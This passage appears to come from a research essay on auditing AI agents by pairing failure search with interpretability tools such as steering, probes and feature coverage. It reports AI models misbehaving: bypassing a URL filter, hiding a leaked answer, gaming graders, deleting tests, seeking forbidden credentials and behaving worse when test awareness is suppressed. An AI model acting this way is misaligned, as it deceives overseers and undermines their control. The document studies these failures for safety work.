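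The strongest evidence comes from training the model differently. Anthropic had built practice tasks in which a legitimate obstacle makes success impossible and the model earns a reward only for accepting failure. It left these tasks out of the training for the final version of Mythos 5, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy, and now regards this as a mistake. It later trained another version from a checkpoint midway through training, with a wider set of such alignment tasks.

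Anthropic scored biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10 in 12 stressful scenarios. The average was about 5.2 at the midway checkpoint, 4.1 for the final Mythos 5 and 2.8 for the version with more alignment tasks. Leaving out the additional tasks therefore probably left the final model worse than it needed to be. But the fact that these tasks reduced the problem doesn't show what caused it, and the midway checkpoint already had it.

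In a related experiment, Anthropic trained a variant of Opus 4.8 to exploit flaws in its tasks. The variant carried out a simplified version of another company's security incident in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary models did. This shows that rewarding such exploits can produce similar misconduct. The same cause is suspected in Mythos 5 but has not been confirmed.

Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Järviniemi and colleagues also suspect that training favored models whose conclusions help them finish tasks, but they call their evidence indirect because they lack information about the training. METR may be able to say more because Anthropic agreed to give it an initial eight weeks of wide access to transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information. METR does not appear to have published findings on these incidents yet.

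### Which question does each method answer?

A cause can be a condition that triggers the behavior, a computation inside the model, or something in its training. None of the methods used on these cases covers all three.

| Method | Condition in the situation | Computation in the model | Cause in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated reasoning and follow-up questions | Suggests what to test | Suggestive, and misleading for Mythos 5 | No |
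| Counterfactual resampling | Yes, for each condition edited | Indirect clues | No |
| AIProbe | Only whether the task was solvable | No | No |
| Simulated replication | Shows whether the behavior recurs | No | No |
| Activation explainers | No | Leads to check | No |
| Finding a feature and steering it | No | Yes, in part | Only when researchers already know what training changed |
| Searching training records | No | No | Suggests candidates |
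| Retraining with one change | No | No | Yes, for that change |

The behavioral methods identified the conditions for Mythos 5's dangerous behavior fairly well. The model kept going unless it had just read an unambiguous statement about its target or its limits, and sometimes it kept going even then. A developer can act on this by repeating the limits often, providing a way to quit and blocking the connection. The retraining experiment partly explained the role of training. Training on more alignment tasks reduced the biased reasoning, but its original cause is unknown.

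Nobody has yet established whether Mythos 5 internally represented the internet as real and attacked anyway, or never inferred this from the evidence. If it knew the internet was real, teaching it to weigh evidence better would not fix the fault. Interpretability is the approach best suited to distinguishing these two possibilities, but in this case it produced only hints.

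## Ways to combine search and explanation

A hint from a model's activations is weak support for a conclusion, but it may be enough to choose the next test. This is the main argument for running search and explanation as one loop. Researchers use an explanation to decide where to test, the results support or refute it, and each new failure is another case to explain.

For the invented maintenance agent, an activation explainer might produce the words "disposable copies" while the agent plans a migration. That proves little by itself, but a tester could then write 1,000 jobs in which disk space is short and the agent is able to delete the backups. If the agent deletes them in some of these jobs, the tester can rerun those jobs without the deadline, then steer against the suspected feature to see whether it affects the deletions. If the agent never deletes them, the lead was probably wrong,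 and the tester has used 1,000 runs to check it.

Search and explanation can each make up for a weakness in the other. A search does no better than guessing when nothing shows that it is getting closer, and explanations are easy to produce but hard to confirm. But a second source of evidence doesn't automatically improve an audit, since auditors on AuditBench often had good leads and failed to use them. Researchers have tried at least four ways of combining search and explanation, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

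### Features as a guide for the search

Neuron coverage gave fuzzers little help, and one possible remedy is to count interpretable features instead of neurons. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is Enough*, tried this for a related purpose, writing training data. Their measure, feature activation coverage, is

FAC = (relevant features active in the new data) / (relevant features active in the reference data)

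The reference data is a large collection of text from the task the model is supposed to learn. The method works as follows:

1. A sparse autoencoder lists the features that become active somewhere in the reference data, and a language model picks out those relevant to the task.
2. The same autoencoder processes the existing training data. Any relevant feature that is active only in the reference data counts as missing.
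3. For each missing feature, a language model writes a few texts based on the feature's description, and the autoencoder measures how strongly each text activates it.
4. The language model sees one text that activated the feature strongly and one that did so weakly, and writes more. The method keeps only the texts that pass a threshold.

The autoencoder's check in the last two steps matters because a text can match a feature's description without activating the feature.

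Li and colleagues used 2,000 texts written this way to train a model that followed instructions about as well as one trained by an earlier method on 300,000. Coverage also correlated strongly with the trained model's performance (0.95, where 1 is perfect). These results are about training, so they are only indirect evidence that the measure would help a tester find failures. Xu, Roslan and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *NeuronFuzz*. They found that fuzzing language models for safety failures worked better with internal signals as feedback.

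A tester could adapt feature coverage to the maintenance agent by using records of real jobs as the reference data. If real tickets often activate a feature for "irreversible change" and the test tickets never do, the tester knows what kind of ticket to write next. But a feature counts as missing only if it appears in the reference data, so this method would not reveal a trigger that hasn't yet occurred in real use.

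Counting features one at a time also misses combinations. One test with a full disk and another with a deadline would cover both features without testing them together. The tester could count pairs instead, but 1,000 relevant features form about 500,000 pairs, and catching a trigger with three parts would require counting about 166 million triples. The tester therefore needs a reason to try some combinations first, and an explanation of the agent's behavior might provide one.

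### What a lead is worth

An illustration with invented numbers shows how much a good explanation can save. Suppose that an agent causes a catastrophe in 1 run in a million. With random testing, a tester needs about 3 million runs for a 95% chance of seeing one. Now suppose that an explanation points to a particular kind of situation, such as jobs where space runs out halfway through. These make up 1 in 1,000 real jobs, and the agent fails in 1 in 1,000 of them. Since

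1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

this region contains all the failures, and about 3,000 runs inside it are enough.

If the explanation is wrong and the failures lie outside the region it identifies, a tester who samples only that region will never see one. The solution is a mixture like DNV's, with 90% of the runs drawn from the region and 10% from the ordinary distribution, which also keeps the importance weights from exceeding 10.

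| | Only random testing | Only the region | 90% region, 10% ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs needed if the explanation is right | 3 million | 3,000 | about 3,300 |
| Runs needed if it is wrong | 3 million | No number is enough | about 30 million |
| Weight of a failure inside the region | 1 | 0.001 | about 0.0011 |
| Weight of a failure outside it | 1 | Never seen | 10 |

The ordinary runs waste little effort when the explanation is right, and they keep the estimated failure rate correct on average when the explanation is wrong. But about 330 of them won't find much. Even if none fails, the failure rate elsewhere could still be as high as about 1 in 110. A tester who finds no failures in the region after a few thousand runs should drop the lead rather than continue to 30 million.

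Leads don't have to be very reliable, because checking one takes few runs. The tester could check ten leads in 30,000 runs, or 1% of the runs random testing needs, so even an explainer that is right only one time in ten could help, though it would be nearly useless for certifying that an agent is safe.

The savings also depend on how easily the tester can produce situations inside the region. This is easy if the explanation identifies a condition in the ticket, such as a full disk. If it identifies only an internal feature, the tester may have to draw about 3 million tickets to find 3,000 that activate it. This can still be worthwhile, because reading a ticket takes much less computing than carrying out the whole job, but the saving is smaller than a thousandfold.

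### Suppressing the recognition of a test

Testers can also use an explanation to change the test. If a model behaves well because it recognizes an audit, they can try to remove that recognition from its activations and rerun the audit.

Anthropic did this for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. It built steering vectors from pairs of prompts that differed in whether they described a test. In one pair, the first prompt described the assistant as "undergoing testing via a simulated conversation with a user", and the second described it as simply having a conversation. During the audit, Anthropic subtracted one vector at a time from the model's activations at every layer. The steering strength was about the highest that didn't make the output strange, roughly a tenth of the typical size of an activation in the middle of the model. As a control, Anthropic also steered with vectors from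 pairs unrelated to testing, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it.

Of the four test-related vectors, only the one from the pair about conversations had a substantial effect. When it was suppressed, Opus 4.6 less often mentioned being tested and misbehaved moderately more. The increase in misbehavior was largest for cooperating with misuse and with harmful standing instructions. The model's rate of misbehavior rose above that of unsteered Opus 4.5 but stayed below that of Sonnet 4.5.

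On narrower tests, suppression made almost no difference. The model's rates of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime stayed near zero. Its scores on biology questions didn't change, so Anthropic found no sign that it was hiding its knowledge.

Anthropic repeated the experiment on later models:

| Model | Strength of steering | Vectors with a clear effect | Where misbehavior rose most |
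|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 0.1 | One of four | Cooperating with misuse and harmful instructions |
| Mythos Preview, an early version (April 2026) | 0.1 | All three | Cooperating with misuse |
| Mythos 5 (June 2026) | 0.01 | One of three | Accepting authorization it couldn't verify, and bypassing approval steps |

The steered version of Mythos Preview still misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 without steering. Mythos Preview's average score for deceiving users rose slightly with steering, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10. Anthropic reports that the internal representations of Sonnet 5, another model from 2026, could largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this awareness had so far affected its behavior only modestly.

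The result for Mythos 5 is the most worrying for a maintenance agent, because accepting doubtful authorization and skipping approval steps are how such an agent would end up deleting something it shouldn't. Anthropic noticed that in the transcripts that changed most, the model's reasoning often identified the problem, but the model went ahead anyway. Awareness of a test may therefore make the model act on a concern more than it helps the model notice one.

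### Did steering remove only the awareness?

Anthropic offers two explanations for the increase in Opus 4.6. The model might really be more willing to help with misuse in real use than in audits. Or checking whether it is being tested might be part of how it recognizes misuse, in which case it would also do this in real use and be just as careful. Mowshowitz commented that it shouldn't be so difficult to find out which is true. One way would be to apply the same steering to real attempts at misuse. If the model became more cooperative there too, the steering would be weakening its recognition of misuse in general, and the steered audit would overstate the model's willingness to help with misuse in real use.

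Steering can also change behavior for reasons unrelated to test awareness. Suppose the average misbehavior score is 1.5 without steering, 1.9 with test awareness suppressed and 1.7 with a control vector about trains. Half of the increase would have nothing to do with tests. This is a concern for Mythos 5, where the control vectors' effects on misbehavior were "of comparable or smaller magnitude" relative to that of the strongest test-related vector. Only the test-related vector also clearly reduced how often the model mentioned being tested.

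The vector that worked on Opus 4.6 may also change how conversational and friendly the model is. Anthropic cites Aranguri and Bloom for this finding and says that some internal experiments support it. On Mythos 5, the same vector had no effect beyond the noise, although the steering was much weaker.

Experiments on destructive actions show that steering can easily affect safety through an unexpected mechanism. Anthropic took records of real coding sessions in which an earlier version of Mythos Preview had taken a destructive action, cut each one off just before that action, and had the model continue under different kinds of steering. Vectors for "peaceful" and "relaxed" made it deliberate less and take more destructive actions. Vectors for frustration and paranoia had the opposite effect. A tester unaware of how the vectors affect deliberation could easily misread these results.

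Amplifying a dangerous-sounding feature can reduce the dangerous behavior. In one session, the model had searched a running program's memory for login credentials that it wasn't supposed to have. It searched less when Anthropic strengthened an "unsafe and risky code" feature, because it more often refused the task as unsafe. Weakening the feature also reduced the searching, but because the model kept to ordinary methods. A tester who amplified the feature to provoke a failure might see only refusals and wrongly conclude that the model was safe.

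Suppression may also be incomplete. In the blackmail test, steering nearly eliminated Opus 4.6's statements about being tested. But Anthropic used an activation oracle to examine 50 activations from each transcript and found that signs of unstated awareness had become less common, though they were still frequent. Measurements of awareness are also uncertain. For Mythos 5, Anthropic compared natural language autoencoders, probes and the model's own answers about how artificial the situation seemed. The three methods agreed only weakly about which transcripts showed awareness. In audit scenarios built from real coding sessions, the probes gave scores close to those for real use, but the other two methods found much more awareness.

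A steered audit is therefore best used as a stress test. A large increase in dangerous behavior would be a good reason to delay a release and investigate, but a small one is only weak evidence that the model behaves the same when it isn't being watched.

### Letting activations choose which transcripts to read

Developers produce far more transcripts during training than anyone can read. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic used the model's features to decide which ones to examine. It listed concepts, including deception, reward hacking and distress, and found the features that matched them. It then sampled transcripts from training and flagged any in which one of these features peaked higher than in 99% of a comparison set. Claude models grouped the flagged transcripts and removed the uninteresting ones, such as those where the model was only reading about deception or writing fiction. Researchers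 then read the most worrying cases.

In one flagged episode, the model was supposed to delete some files, but a bug had left it without the deletion tool. It emptied them instead, and a feature labeled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active as it considered doing so. A script that checked only whether the files still existed would have passed this run. In another episode, a "strategic manipulation" feature became active as the model searched the computer for the criteria that would determine its score. It eventually found them.

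These are case studies, so they show that the method can find real problems but not what share of them it finds. Its value for rare failures depends on how much it narrows the search. Suppose that a million transcripts contain ten real failures, and that one feature flags 1% of all transcripts, including eight of the ten. About 1 in 1,250 flagged transcripts would then contain a failure, compared with 1 in 100,000 of all transcripts. This is an 80-fold improvement, but it still leaves 10,000 transcripts to sort. If 50 such features fired independently, the method would flag about 40% of all transcripts, which is why Anthropic needed other models to filter the results.

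For Mythos 5, Anthropic switched to probes and ran them on every transcript for most of the later stages of training. Some useful flags came from unexpected probes. For example, a probe for boredom flagged a run in which the model copied from a finished solution in a project's version history and reported a clean result without mentioning the source. An automated investigator also used a natural language autoencoder to look for differences between the model's activations and its stated reasoning.

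One such difference appeared in an audit where the instructions forbade direct internet access. After a filter blocked its first attempt, the model wrote that it would just check whether the network was reachable. It then split the web address into pieces that the filter wouldn't recognize. The autoencoder described this as a "string concatenation trick to bypass URL filter". A careful reader could have seen this from the command alone, but the description makes the command easier to find among thousands of harmless ones.

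Activations can also help investigators interpret a failure they found another way. The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* reports that Anthropic, while monitoring its coding tool Claude Code, found clear cover-ups by earlier versions of Mythos Preview in fewer than one in a million transcripts. An audit of a few thousand sessions would almost never catch something so rare.

In one cover-up during internal use, the model had instructions not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. An overly broad search displayed the answer anyway. The model submitted the leaked number and widened its margin of error to avoid suspicion. Anthropic found no worrying features active when the model wrote the search, but features associated with cheating became strongly active once the answer appeared. This supports the view that the model saw the answer by accident and then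 decided to hide it. The command log would look much the same if the model had planned the leak from the start.

A method like this misses any concept that its tools don't represent. In another run, Mythos Preview deleted a test file despite instructions not to modify any tests. Descriptions of its activations mentioned a grader at about 10% of positions, but Anthropic found no matching feature in its sparse autoencoder, which may have been too small to learn one. Anthropic also tried to measure awareness of graders in Mythos 5 with sparse autoencoders and couldn't. Using only sparse autoencoder features, it would have seen no sign of this awareness in either model.

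### Turning many failures into a readable rule

A successful search can return hundreds of failing runs, each with hundreds of steps. Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles*, made the search return a rule that people can read. Their rules use signal temporal logic to describe the disturbances that lead to a failure, rather than a safety requirement. For a crosswalk, a rule might be that the pedestrian walks slowly for two seconds and then keeps speeding up.

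The method searches for rules that describe disturbances likely to occur and cause failures, much as adaptive stress testing searches for such disturbances in single runs. Corso and Kochenderfer tested it on a car turning left across traffic and a car approaching a crosswalk. It found more failures, and more likely ones, than an importance sampling method did, and its rules remained readable.

For the maintenance agent, suppose that 1 job in 500 has a full disk, that 1 in 100 has a deadline, and that the two are independent. The agent deletes the backups in half of the jobs that have both. A tester might then compare these rules:

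| Rule | Jobs that meet it | Share of those that fail | Share of all failures covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| The disk is full | 1 in 500 | 0.5% | 100% |
| There is a deadline | 1 in 100 | 0.1% | 100% |
| Both | 1 in 50,000 | 50% | 100% |
| Both, and the customer is a particular bank | 1 in 5 million | 50% | 1% |

The rule with both conditions is the most useful. Adding the bank as a third condition makes the rule longer without making failure any more likely, and the longer rule would leave 99% of the failures unexplained. A search that happened to start from the bank's tickets could easily return the longer rule, so the tester should test it by changing the customer and running the agent again.

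A rule of this kind explains what triggers the deletion, but not the computation behind it. The tester can use the rule to decide where to search next, but the rule can include only conditions the tester chose to record. If the agent's behavior depends on the ticket's impatient tone, a rule about disks and deadlines may fit the known failures fairly well but fail on new ones.

Some later failure models are harder to interpret. Delecki and colleagues' neural network can generate several kinds of failure, but an engineer can't tell from its weights what the failures have in common. Moss and colleagues' statistical model is easier to interpret because their runway tests varied only two conditions, so a tester can plot the boundary between safe and unsafe landings. With more conditions, a tester could sample many failures from a learned model and fit a readable rule to them.

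The evidence for readable rules comes mostly from physical machines, whose speeds and distances are easy to put into a formula. For a software agent, the tester could record tool calls, free disk space and the time left before a deadline. A language model would have to judge conditions such as "the engineer seems to have approved this", and its mistakes would carry over into the rule.

### When both halves share a blind spot

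Suppose that search misses 20% of dangerous agents and explanation also misses 20%. Together they miss only 4% if their mistakes are independent, but still 20% if they fail on the same agents.

Running search and explanation as a loop can make the overlap worse. In the illustration with a region, suppose a second kind of failure occurs outside the region and is as common in real use as the first. A tester who does 3,300 runs and sends 90% of them to the region should expect about three failures of the first kind and about 0.0003 of the second, so almost every failure found will fit the explanation. A tester who takes this as confirmation may send even more runs to the region, although the tests provide almost no evidence about the rest of the agent's behavior.

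The people and models that run the loop can share assumptions too. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a commentary on one of Anthropic's reports, warns that evaluators may agree because of what they have in common, since they come largely from one model family. The same concern applies to the explanations, because Anthropic trained an earlier version of Mythos Preview to put that model's activations into words, and Claude models helped sort the flagged transcripts. A bias common to Claude models could therefore affect the auditor, the explainer and the filter at once. Planting known failures would help show whether the whole loop catches them.

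Tests miss some dangerous behavior because they don't include the situations where it occurs. Suppressing a model's awareness of being tested can't add a scenario that nobody has written, such as the security exercises in which Claude models broke into real systems in 2026.

Developers can also create a blind spot by acting on what they find. Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems that its probes had revealed, but it never rewarded or penalized the model directly for its probe scores. Doing so could have taught the model to avoid activations that the probes detect. Repeated fixes could have a similar but weaker effect if developers keep changing the training until the probes stop flagging problems, then treat the lack of flags as evidence of safety. Developers could guard against this by reserving some probes for the final check and never using them to guide training.

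### Costs and access

The four designs need very different access and resources:

| Design | What the tester needs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage over features | The model's activations and a trained sparse autoencoder | Training the autoencoder and checking its labels |
| Audits with awareness suppressed | The ability to change activations during a run | Repeating the audit for every vector and control |
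| Transcripts chosen by activations | Activations from a large number of runs | Sorting and reading what the method flags |
| Readable failure rules | Inputs, outputs and a simulator | Finding enough failures to fit a rule |

Steered audits quickly become expensive because they run each scenario many times. Anthropic limited its Mythos 5 experiment to 200 scenarios and ran each one without steering, with each of three test-related vectors and with each of five controls, for a total of at least 1,800 sessions. The scenarios were also a favorable sample, because Anthropic had chosen ones in which the model often mentioned being tested.

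Outside testers of commercial models usually can't read or change activations without the developer's help, so fitting rules to failing runs is often the only one of these designs they can use alone. Open-weight models may offer a partial way around this. Li and colleagues found similar features in models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, and missing features identified with one model helped them write training data for another. A tester could similarly use an open model's features to choose tickets, then run them on the closed agent. This could suggest situations the tester had overlooked, but it wouldn't reveal what the closed agent computes in those situations.
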